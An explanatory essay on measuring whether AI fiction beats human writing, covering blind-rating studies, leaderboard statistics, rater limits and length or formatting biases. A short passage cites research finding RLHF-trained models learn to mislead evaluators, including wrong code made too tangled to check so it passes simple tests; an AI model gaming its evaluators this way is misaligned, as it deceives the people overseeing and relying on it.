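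Researchers usually withhold the author's name to keep prejudice about AI from affecting the ratings. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) instead assigned author labels at random. They told half the readers that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who wrote it. Because each label appeared equally often on human and AI stories, its effect cancelled out when the researchers compared the texts, and they could measure the prejudice in the same experiment. Readers gave higher ratings to ChatGPT's stories and also to stories they believed a person had written. AI stories labelled as human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

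Readers who aren't told who wrote a story may still guess that it was AI. Appel and colleagues didn't mention AI until the end of their survey, and the readers who then said they suspected it had already reported slightly less absorption and enjoyment. The correlation doesn't show whether suspicion spoiled the story for them or a dull story made them suspicious.

It therefore helps to ask raters at the end who they think wrote each text and compare their guesses with the truth. If the guesses are no better than chance, any prejudice affects the model's texts and the human writers' texts equally. In two further experiments by Sears and Weisberg, 905 readers guessed no better than chance overall. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did better than the rest, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction did not. So heavy chatbot users may be harder to blind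 than critics.

### Many readers and few stories

In the published version of Sears and Weisberg's main experiment, 1,682 readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Each person read one of six stories, so each story had about 280 readers, which is plenty to establish how well it does with the public.

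But the experiment used only three stories on each side, and the AI generated its three from the human ones, according to the Beijing News report *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). That makes three matched pairs. If the AI version were better for exactly half of all the stories the researchers might have chosen, it would still win all three pairs one time in eight. Adding readers wouldn't reduce that chance, because they would be reading the same six stories. Three other human writers might have produced the opposite result. And if the AI worked from the human stories, people supplied the ideas for both sides.

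The same caution applies to a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in support of their findings. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. With that many readers, the 54% figure has almost no sampling error for the passages in the quiz. How well it would hold for other passages depends on how many passages the quiz included and how the newspaper chose them.

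Appel and colleagues had 380 readers each read one of 200 stories, 100 by students and 100 by ChatGPT on the same topics. With about two readers per story, they learned very little about any single story, but they could compare student and ChatGPT stories in general. On a seven-point scale, readers reported an average absorption of 4.90 in the students' stories and 4.65 in ChatGPT's. The two groups of stories scored about the same on enjoyment, novelty and appreciation (whether a text was moving or thought-provoking).

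The evidence for a gap in absorption is weak. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and as many as one in six studies comparing four outcomes would find at least one. Appel and colleagues attribute the gap to the students' far more frequent use of "I" and "me". If they are right, asking ChatGPT for a first-person story might have closed it. The study also used GPT-3.5, in September 2023, which is now a very old model.

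The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they tested different models on different stories and neither set out to find the strongest human competition. Appel and colleagues' design is the better one to copy. If Sears and Weisberg had spread their 1,682 readers over 200 stories, each story would still have had about eight readers.

Farrell's Italian test used only 20 readers and three stories, two by AI and one by Moravia. The AI stories received slightly higher ratings, and more readers preferred them. But because two of the three stories were by AI, they would have received about two-thirds of the first choices if readers had chosen at random. One story also can't represent Moravia's work, let alone the best Italian fiction.

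### Fifty authors and their imitators

The most informative test against skilled writers is still Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. A later version increased the number of lay raters from 131 to 516, all college-educated. Together with the 28 experts, they made 10,920 judgments.

The researchers took a passage by each of the 50 authors, who include Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and wrote a detailed description of what happens in it. For each author, three MFA writers then used that content to write an imitation, guided by 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt.

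For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passage that the contest was based on. Each fine-tuned model produced one excerpt, which was compared with each of the three human excerpts for the same author, making 90 pairs in total.

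Raters saw each pair in random order, with the author's real passage beside it when they were judging style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose raters pick the AI excerpt with probability p. The odds of picking it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of picking the human excerpt are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

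With a win rate of p = 0.74, the odds in favour of the AI are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the square of that is about 8.1. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means fewer than three wins for every loss, not eight. The win rate equals the square root of the odds ratio divided by one plus that square root.

| AI excerpts | Question | Expert raters: odds ratio | Expert raters: AI win rate | Lay raters: odds ratio | Lay raters: AI win rate |
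|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The win rates for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' own predictions, and those for the prompted models follow from the formula.

Lay raters thought the AI's excerpts were better written whether the models were prompted or fine-tuned. Experts chose the prompted models' writing only 27% of the time, but chose the fine-tuned models' writing 58% of the time. The uncertainty range for the 58% is about 52% to 63%, so the experts' preference could be small. They were much more decisive about style.

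Part of the reversal may come from better blinding. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, the higher an excerpt scored on Pangram, the less often the experts chose it. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning removed the clichés and other habits that experts dislike in AI prose. But the three stylistic features they measured accounted for only about a quarter of the link between detectability and the experts' choices. Some experts may simply have recognised a chatbot and marked it down, as readers do when they see a label. If so, 27% understates how good the prompted excerpts were, and the fine-tuned contest was the first in which the experts were really blind.

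The contest also suited the fine-tuned model in some ways. The researchers had trained it for the exact task on everything the author had published, 22 books in Haruki Murakami's case, while the MFA writers had 20 excerpts. GPT-4o then corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and lapses of logic in its output, and the researchers generated a new excerpt when one left out part of the required content. This is fair if the claim is about the whole procedure, but the 58% doesn't apply to a model that someone simply asks for a story. Raters were also told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when judging quality, which may favour a smooth imitation over a strange and brilliant one.

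Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. Each model wrote only one excerpt, so that count could change if the models wrote again. The count also combines the judgments of all the raters, and 21 of the 24 people who judged each pair were lay raters.

The human opponents were talented, and several have since won fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers. But they were early in their careers and were writing in somebody else's voice to somebody else's outline, which few good writers would choose to do to show their ability. The model also didn't have to beat the best of them. If the quality of the four excerpts for an author is normally distributed, a writer who beats each of three rivals 58% of the time comes first only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter if all four writers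 were equal.

Most importantly, the study did not compare the model with the authors being imitated, such as Rushdie and Atwood. The researchers had the original passages and showed them to raters as a reference for judging style, but left them out of the quality comparison. Including them would be the obvious next step. Raters would have to say whether they recognised a passage, and the researchers would need passages published after the model's training, but both are manageable. At present the study supports the claim that fine-tuned AI can beat promising professional writers at short imitations, as judged by both experts and the public.

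None of the tests described here used the models of late 2026. The fine-tuned models' win would probably hold or grow with newer models, since there is little reason to expect a better model to imitate worse after the same training. But the 27% for prompted models may be badly out of date, and these tests can't show how far the newest models have closed that gap without fine-tuning.

### From excerpts to books

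Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the 450-word limit by arguing that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer has to sustain throughout a longer work. They also note that people write novels piece by piece. This is a reasonable case for using excerpts to test prose. But a 100,000-word novel contains more than 200 passages of 450 words, and much of what readers value in it lies in how those passages connect, such as how a character changes or how earlier chapters prepare for the ending. A model could therefore win a comparison on every passage and still write a bad novel.

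In August 2025, the novelist Lawrence predicted that humans would win every time if he could persuade authors to write 20,000-word novellas and enough people to read eight of them, but he didn't test this. He also points out that the people who vote in his contests like books but don't much care for very short fiction. In an earlier round, six of the eight entries scored three stars or less. When raters dislike the form, low marks for every entry can hide a real difference between the writers.

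For whole books, the evidence so far comes from sales. Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies than the human-written ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI already writes better novels, but it is far from a blind test. People who generate books quickly may also spend less on editing, covers and advertising, and some buyers will have avoided books they suspected were written by AI. The comparison also depends on detecting AI writing. Fine-tuned prose that escapes a detector would count as human, so the books in the AI group may be the clumsiest of the AI-generated ones.

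A proper test with novels would be expensive but possible. A 90,000-word novel takes about six hours to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater would need twelve hours to compare two. Fifty pairs with nine raters each would take 5,400 hours of reading. At the $15 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their lay raters, that is $81,000, a small sum for an AI company. Publishers could supply good, finished human novels that are not yet on sale, so neither the raters nor the model would have seen them. The model would then write a novel from the premise of each one.

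### Prize juries as expert tests

Literary prizes come closer than most experiments to testing whether AI writing is superhuman, because they draw many entries and an experienced jury looks for the best one rather than an acceptable one. The most useful example is Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award for very short science fiction, which permits the use of AI and asks entrants to declare it. In 2016, a story that researchers produced with a program passed the first round of screening. In 2022, a story written with AI assistance won one of the award's lesser prizes.

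Because entrants declare their use of AI, the organisers can compare its share of the entries with its share of the prizes. If a tenth of the entries used AI, its users had no visible advantage if they won a tenth of the prizes, and did far better than the rest if they won half. Even the second result would need careful interpretation, since a person with a model can submit many more stories and so win more often without writing better ones.

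A contest entry that declares its use of AI is usually joint work, where a person chose the idea, threw away the bad drafts and edited the good one. A prize for it shows that a person with a model can satisfy the jury. To learn what the model can do alone, someone would have to enter its text unedited and keep a record of how they produced it. Jurors also talk to one another before they decide, so a five-member jury's verdict is closer to one observation than to five.

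Two disputes in 2026, at the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize for African Writing, are much weaker evidence because they were about whether writers had used AI at all. The Caine committee reviewed its winner's drafts and cleared the writer. A reader's feeling that a story sounds like a chatbot doesn't establish who wrote it, and until that is known, the story's success can't be counted for either side. A prize could get much better evidence if its jurors agreed in advance to judge a few unedited stories by a model among the entries, all of them anonymous, and it then published how far each of the model's stories got.

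## Telling a real tie from raters who have reached their limit

Blind tests between good writers tend to end with win rates near 50%, which are hard to interpret. The texts may be equally good, or the raters may be unable to tell which is better. There may also be too few votes to show that the true win rate is near 50%.

### From votes to ratings

Four hundred models make about 80,000 pairs, far too many to test each one properly. Leaderboards therefore give every model a single number, its rating, using the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Reward models use the same formula to score texts, but here the number belongs to a writer. Most leaderboards put it on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players. If two writers have ratings R_A and R_B, then

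P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), so a model that beats another 60% of the time is rated about 70 points higher.

### The price of a small margin

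Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for the number of decisive votes (votes that aren't ties) needed to detect a margin of δ:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Elo gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model | Decisive votes needed |
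|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 79,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 42 | 56.0% | 731 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 |

The rule assumes that the votes are independent, but votes on the same two stories are not independent evidence about the writers. Under Lee's correction, votes with a pairwise correlation of ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent votes, however many there are. A correlation of only 0.001 sets that limit at 1,000, which is too few to detect a 55% win rate. This is another reason to use many requests. Putting more raters on each pair also helps little when the margin is small. A panel of nine raters who are each right 52% of the time is right only about 55% of the time.

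Lee also warns against treating a failure to find a difference as proof of a tie. If a model wins 100 of 200 votes, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 57%. A tester who wants to claim a tie should say beforehand how small a margin counts as a tie, and collect enough votes to rule out anything larger. Ruling out margins above 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 votes, even if they split evenly.

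Margins this small are common on current leaderboards. Arena (2026) runs a website where visitors make a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. On 22 November 2026, its creative-writing board had Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,525 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,518 each. The board drew on 1.5 million votes over 425 models. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 7,000, and its rating would still be uncertain by about 8 points either way, which is too much to rank the top four. The fifteenth entry had 1,482 points, so by the formula the leader would beat it only 56% of the time.

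Close contests between models used to be rarer. In older Arena data, Lee found 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, and only six (17.6%) had margins of 10 percentage points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes 506 votes to detect. The median among all 34 was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes. By the November 2026 ratings, every pair among the top fifteen models for creative writing has a margin of 10 points or less.

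Professional writers don't separate the leaders much better. On Hemingway-bench, a leaderboard run by the training-data company Surge AI, screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers compare models blind. The latest scores in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* are 1,110 for Claude Fable 5, 1,105 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1,095 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,093 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 95% ranges extend about 20 points either side, so all four overlap. In an earlier version of *Hemingway-bench*, Fable 5 led the second-placed model by 43 points. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models.

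### Four causes of an even split

The leading models may be close together because they write equally well. But they may also differ in ways that raters miss, or the raters' tastes may cancel out. Or the requests may be too easy, since a great writer has little room to improve on a competent one in a two-line birthday greeting. The tester can distinguish these causes by planting flaws in the texts, showing raters the same pair again, comparing the verdicts of two halves of the panel, and setting harder assignments:

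| Cause of the even split | Planted flaws | Same rater and pair, later | Two random half-panels | Harder assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal texts | Raters catch small ones | Choices change at random | Agree at about chance | Still even |
| Differences raters miss | Raters catch only large ones | Choices change at random | Agree at about chance | Usually still even |
| Opposed tastes | Raters catch small ones | Choices mostly repeat | Agree at about chance | Still even |
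| Easy requests | Raters catch small ones | Choices change at random | Agree at about chance | A gap opens |

If raters repeat their choices and the half-panels also agree, but the overall result is still 50%, then each writer is better at different requests, and the tie between the writers is real even though their individual texts aren't tied.

Planting flaws means damaging a good text by known amounts to find the smallest difference raters notice. Surge AI describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. A tester could add one, three or six such contradictions to copies of a story and ask raters to choose between each copy and the original. Suppose they chose the original 52%, 60% and 90% of the time. These raters would hardly notice a single contradiction, so a tie between two other stories wouldn't show that both had the same number of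 contradictions.

This test can make raters look more perceptive than they are. Two copies of a story differ in only a few places, so the flaw is easy to find, whereas two different stories differ everywhere. A better test would plant the flaw in one of two stories that have tied and measure how far the win rate moves. A more serious problem is that the test measures how well raters notice damage, while a superhuman text would presumably have extra merit. A reader might catch every continuity error and still miss a subtle structure. Comparing an acclaimed author's early drafts with the finished story would come closer to testing whether raters notice merit, because the differences include improvements that a skilled writer thought worth making.

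### The same rater, asked again

Having a rater judge the same pair twice shows whether their choice was settled or random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Random answers would have matched less than half the time, because raters could also answer "about the same", but the 59% comes from only 29 pairs, too few to rule out guessing.

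The earlier formula for how often two raters agree also works for one rater judging twice. A repeat rate of 68% implies that even people judging answers to their own questions would choose their usual favourite only about 80% of the time.

Raters should see the texts in the opposite order the second time, so that a habit of choosing the left-hand text isn't mistaken for a consistent preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) took this precaution when asking people how similar two answers were, and also included pairs of identical answers to check that they were paying attention. Raters gave these pairs the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. In quality comparisons, identical pairs can also be used to measure how often raters choose one text over the other when there is no difference.

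Opposed tastes can be visible even without repeats, if each rater judges enough pairs. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each read 60 pairs of stories, with one story from a model trained to reason before answering and the other from a model without that training. The reasoning models won 55.2% of the votes, and agreement among the readers was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070). One reader chose the reasoning models 80% of the time and another only 36.7%. If all seven had the same 55% chance of choosing them, a reader's share over 60 pairs would rarely fall below about 43% or rise above about 68%.

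The 55.2% therefore describes few of the readers. It also isn't clearly different from 50%. By Lee's rule, confirming a margin that small takes about 970 independent votes, and the study had 420 votes from seven people. More votes would make the average more precise, but the readers would still differ. Averaging the two groups of readers in Marco and colleagues' study, described earlier, could mislead in the same way.

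Whole groups of raters can also have opposed tastes, so a tie among one group needn't be a tie among another. Arena's visitors put Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 almost level, at 1,498 and 1,492. Surge AI's professionals put Fable 5.1 ahead by 50 points, a predicted win rate of 57%, and the two models' ranges don't overlap. Taste may not be the whole explanation, because the requests and model settings also differ between the boards. Overall rankings can hide such disagreements. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that crowd workers and experts disagreed widely on individual comparisons, but that this was hard to see from a leaderboard of only a few models.

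### A measured case of saturation

The clearest measurements of raters reaching their limit come from audio. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared collections of synthetic speech, from older systems with audible glitches to four commercial systems with clean output. They measured the human ceiling, which is how often individual listeners agreed with the majority on pairs that had a clear majority. It was 88.7% for the roughest collection, 83.6% for another with audible glitches and 76.4% for the commercial systems.

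Even 0.764 overstates how consistent the listeners were, because it leaves out the pairs that divided them. If fifteen people judged each pair by tossing a coin, and the researchers counted only the pairs on which at least ten agreed, the ceiling would still be 0.70. Split-half agreement is more informative. Asonitis and colleagues randomly divided the fifteen listeners who judged each commercial pair into two groups and compared the groups' majority verdicts. The verdicts matched only 53% of the time, against 81% for the roughest collection. Each commercial system won between 49% and 51% of the votes.

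So the listeners could barely separate the clips. Half-panels agreed 53% of the time, roughly what one would expect if the typical pair divided listeners 56 to 44. Fifteen votes are too few to establish a preference that weak, which by Lee's rule takes several hundred. Asonitis and colleagues say the result doesn't mean the clips are physically indistinguishable. The comparison between collections is also imperfect, because listeners scored clips individually in the older ones but chose between two clips in the commercial one.

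The study also shows why catching planted flaws isn't enough, although this part tested automatic quality scores instead of people. A clean clip nearly always scored higher than a copy with added noise, and usually higher than a copy with changed pitch or inserted pauses. Yet the scores did little better than chance at predicting which of two different clean clips listeners would prefer.

Something similar seems to happen with text. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared long answers to research questions and agreed less when the systems were close in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system. Nobody appears to have published a comparable series for fiction, in which the same raters judge steadily better stories until their half-panels stop agreeing. Such an experiment would be fairly simple and would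 show how close readers are to their limit with current models.

### Harder assignments

Including easy requests makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose a model ties with a human writer on the 80% of requests that are easy and wins 70% of the time on the 20% that are hard. Its overall win rate is 54%, which takes about 1,640 votes to distinguish from a tie. On the hard requests alone, 66 votes would be enough.

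Those requests are hard to find. Lee tried spending a few votes on each type of request and then concentrating on the most revealing ones. This didn't help with Arena's data, where the differences were spread thinly over many kinds of request. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions for chatbots, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%. The reported median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 percentage points) than on Arena (32.1), although Lee argues that a curated set like MT-Bench produces larger margins. Results did vary less from one question to the next on MT-Bench.

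Testers will probably do better by writing harder assignments than by searching among easy ones. Surge AI includes requests that demand control of style or consistency over a long text, such as a piece in the manner of 1950s Beat poetry. Longer assignments give a writer more chances to show skill, but they also tire raters, who may skim and miss what the extra length was meant to reveal. Some assignments will look revealing by luck, so if the tester uses early votes to choose the revealing ones, the final result should come from new votes. A win on hard assignments also doesn't show that the writer is better at everything people ask for.

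### Why a climbing rating is not enough

Suppose a new model beats an old one 60% of the time, and the old one beats human writers 60% of the time. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds to get 2.25 to 1, so it predicts that the new model will beat human writers 69% of the time. Nobody has compared the new model with human writers, so this prediction depends entirely on the assumption that one number captures how good a writer is.

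The assumption can easily fail. Imagine that 60% of readers like the way AI writes and the other 40% dislike it. The first group prefers the new model to the old and the old to the human, while the second group has the opposite order. Both 60% results hold, but the new model also beats the human only 60% of the time. Suppose developers then released eight more models, each a little further in the same direction, and each beat the one before it 60% of the time. Chaining these results would predict that the tenth model beats human writers 98% of the time. It would actually still win 60% of the time, because the readers who preferred the human would still do so, even though the model's rating was higher.

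Depending on the mixture of readers' tastes, the two 60% results are compatible with the new model beating human writers anywhere from 20% to 100% of the time. The 20% figure requires many readers with circular group preferences, which are probably uncommon, since Zhu and colleagues found few cycles among their designers. But a smaller error in the same direction could still make a modest lead over human writers look overwhelming.

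A leaderboard's operators can check the assumption by pairing its newest models with its oldest ones. If the newest win much less often than their ratings predict, the scale exaggerates progress accumulated over many models. Even a scale that works well for models may not extend to people, and neither Arena's leaderboard nor Hemingway-bench includes a human writer.

Adding a human competitor would take fewer votes than ranking the top models. Fewer than 300 independent votes would usually be enough to tell a 60% win rate from the predicted 69%, while separating Arena's top two models could take 79,000. Arena can't include a human competitor because its visitors expect an answer at once. Surge AI's raters work from a prepared set of requests, so the company could commission answers from several strong writers and enter them anonymously alongside the models' answers.

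## Separating style from substance in the scores

When two texts are about equally good, raters may choose one because it is longer, has a friendlier tone or uses a few bold headings, even if none of these makes the writing better. A style bias is a preference for such surface features beyond what they add to quality. How much they add is hard to measure, because a longer explanation may also explain more.

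Psychologists have long found that people asked for an opinion often don't have one ready, and form one on the spot from whatever stands out. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this also happens when people rate language model output, and that some verdicts reflect surface wording or presentation order. Length and layout stand out before a rater starts reading.

### What sways people and model judges

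Wu and Aji found in *Style Over Substance* (2025, first released in 2023) that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. They proposed rating accuracy and other qualities separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This made language models better judges, particularly of accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' verdicts.

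Length is the best-documented bias. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, the preferred answers were systematically longer, and the models that won more comparisons tended to do worse on the criteria that mattered for patient safety. Model judges differ in how much they favor length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Llama 3.3 chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version slightly more often. When Soumik instead cut answers off partway, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favored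 longer answers when the extra length added content.

People and model judges seem to differ on formatting. Soumik also gave the judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges preferred Markdown, by 40 to 76 percentage points. On 30 of these pairs, those four chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. With only 60 human judgments, 57% is compatible with no preference. The judges are from 2024 and 2025, so current models may behave differently, but anyone who replaces human raters with a model judge should first check whether it favors Markdown.

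The largest body of evidence on tone comes from Arena, which used a language model to sort chatbot answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, which were enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral answers 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. Friendlier models may also have given better answers, and warmth isn't quite flattery. But earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people approve of flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or wordy.

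There is much less evidence about ornate vocabulary. In *CLEAR* (2025), language models rewrote people's arguments, cutting the average length from about 2,116 characters to 1,779 while using longer words. This shows that the models tend to use longer words, but not that raters like them. Clichés put off the expert readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, which suggests that the phrases a model uses most often can also lose it votes.

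Both ease and difficulty of reading can raise scores. Marco and colleagues found that readability counted for more with their mostly lay group of readers than with the experts. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, some programs were wrong but so tangled that evaluators gave up following the logic and instead ran a few simple tests, which the programs passed.

### Adding style to the ratings

The usual correction extends the Bradley–Terry model that leaderboards use for their ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started Arena, explains how. For every vote, the researchers counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer, along with its headings, lists and bold passages. They turned each count into a relative difference:

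z = (count_A − count_B) / (count_A + count_B)

A gap of 20 tokens is hardly noticeable between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and z is only about 0.02 in size. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33. The researchers then rescaled these differences so that they could compare their effects, and added them to the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (R_A − R_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here p is the chance that answer A wins. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is 50% and rises with p. R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings, in log-odds instead of Elo points, and each γ is the weight of one style feature. The program that fits the ratings to the votes now fits the weights as well. The gap R_A − R_B then gives the adjusted win rate, a prediction of how often A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

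Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with a human writer. The log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. If the model's texts are longer, and the extra length accounts for 0.25 of that, the remainder is 0.155, and

1 / (1 + e^(−0.155)) ≈ 0.54

The adjusted win rate is about 54%, which reduces the model's lead from 70 Elo points to 27. The smaller lead is also harder to confirm. By Lee's rule, it takes about 260 decisive votes to distinguish a 60% win rate from a tie and about 1,750 to distinguish 54%, before allowing for uncertainty about the length weight.

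LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length, so 0.25 is realistic. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time when the models were otherwise equal. The weights for lists, headings and bold type were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. An answer one unit ahead on all three would win only about 52% of the time, which fits the weak preference of Soumik's two annotators.

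The same length advantage distorts the result more when two texts are close in quality. If one text has a content advantage of 1.0 in log-odds and its rival gains 0.25 from length, the better text wins 68% of the time instead of 73%. If the content advantage is only 0.1, it wins 46% of the time instead of 52%, so the worse text comes out ahead. The leading models are now close enough for this to matter.

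In 2024 the correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. When Arena later added tone and emoji count to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Llama 4 "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison.

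Other leaderboards have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that also adjusts for how long an answer took to load. But weights fitted to one kind of text may be wrong for another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company went back to unadjusted ratings for answers based on web searches, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. Voters probably also want different things from a ghost story than from a recipe, so testers should estimate the weights from the kind of writing they are testing.

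### Why the regression can't separate length from quality

If one group of raters likes long answers regardless of content, and another likes complete answers, which tend to be longer, both groups could cast exactly the same votes. The regression would then give length the same weight for each group. The adjusted 54% is the better estimate of the model's advantage in quality for the first group, but the raw 60% is better for the second, because the adjustment penalises the model for giving more complete answers.

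LMSYS's figures show how the weight on one feature can partly reflect the effect of another. When the researchers adjusted only for formatting, the weight on lists was 0.111. Once they added length, it fell to 0.031. Long answers contain more lists, so the first weight had included votes associated with length. The weight on length may partly reflect completeness in the same way, but completeness can't be counted and added to the regression as length was. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, and that deciding what counts as a confounder (here, an influence to strip out) partly depends on interpretation.

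Longer answers can score higher even when judges aren't rewarding length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges marked exam-style answers against a rubric. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. But the answers came from two families of models, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520, and their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. If the judges had been rewarding length, the second family should have scored much higher. Longer answers to a given question scored well because they met more of the criteria, while the wordier family used more characters without meeting more of them. Raters without a rubric to keep them focused on content may be more easily swayed by length.

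### Rewriting texts to change their length

A more direct test is to change the length and see whether the verdicts change. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four model judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. They then had the models redraft every summary until it was close to a tenth of its article's length, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

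By then, the average gap was about one word. A judge is unlikely to care about one extra word, so the remaining preference probably comes from something that tends to come with it, such as an extra fact. The fall from 74% to 57% doesn't measure length bias alone either, because redrafting also changes the content. A model that has to expand a short summary will usually add information.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, went further and reversed the length difference, this time with human experts. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or drafting an email to a client, with instructions that asked for excellent, good or intermediate quality. Practising lawyers then compared texts written to different levels and preferred the one with the higher requested level 66.9% of the time.

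But the higher-quality text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. No regression on those votes could have separated the two explanations, because there were almost no pairs in which the better text was shorter. The researchers therefore created such pairs. They kept each excellent text and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

T = 2 × (length of excellent text) − (length of weaker text)

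If the excellent text had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker text would have about 2,000, making it 500 words longer than the excellent text instead of 500 words shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 judgments on pairs they had seen before, with the new version in place of the old. They preferred the excellent text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%, so on average they now chose the text that was meant to be worse.

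To divide the original preference between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helped the excellent text exactly as much as being shorter hurt it:

before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L ≈ 0.133, the part associated with length. Adding them gives Q ≈ 0.070, the part that remains. At equal lengths, the excellent text would win about 57% of the time. Length is associated with about 66% of the excellent text's original advantage, but that share is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 44% to 94%.

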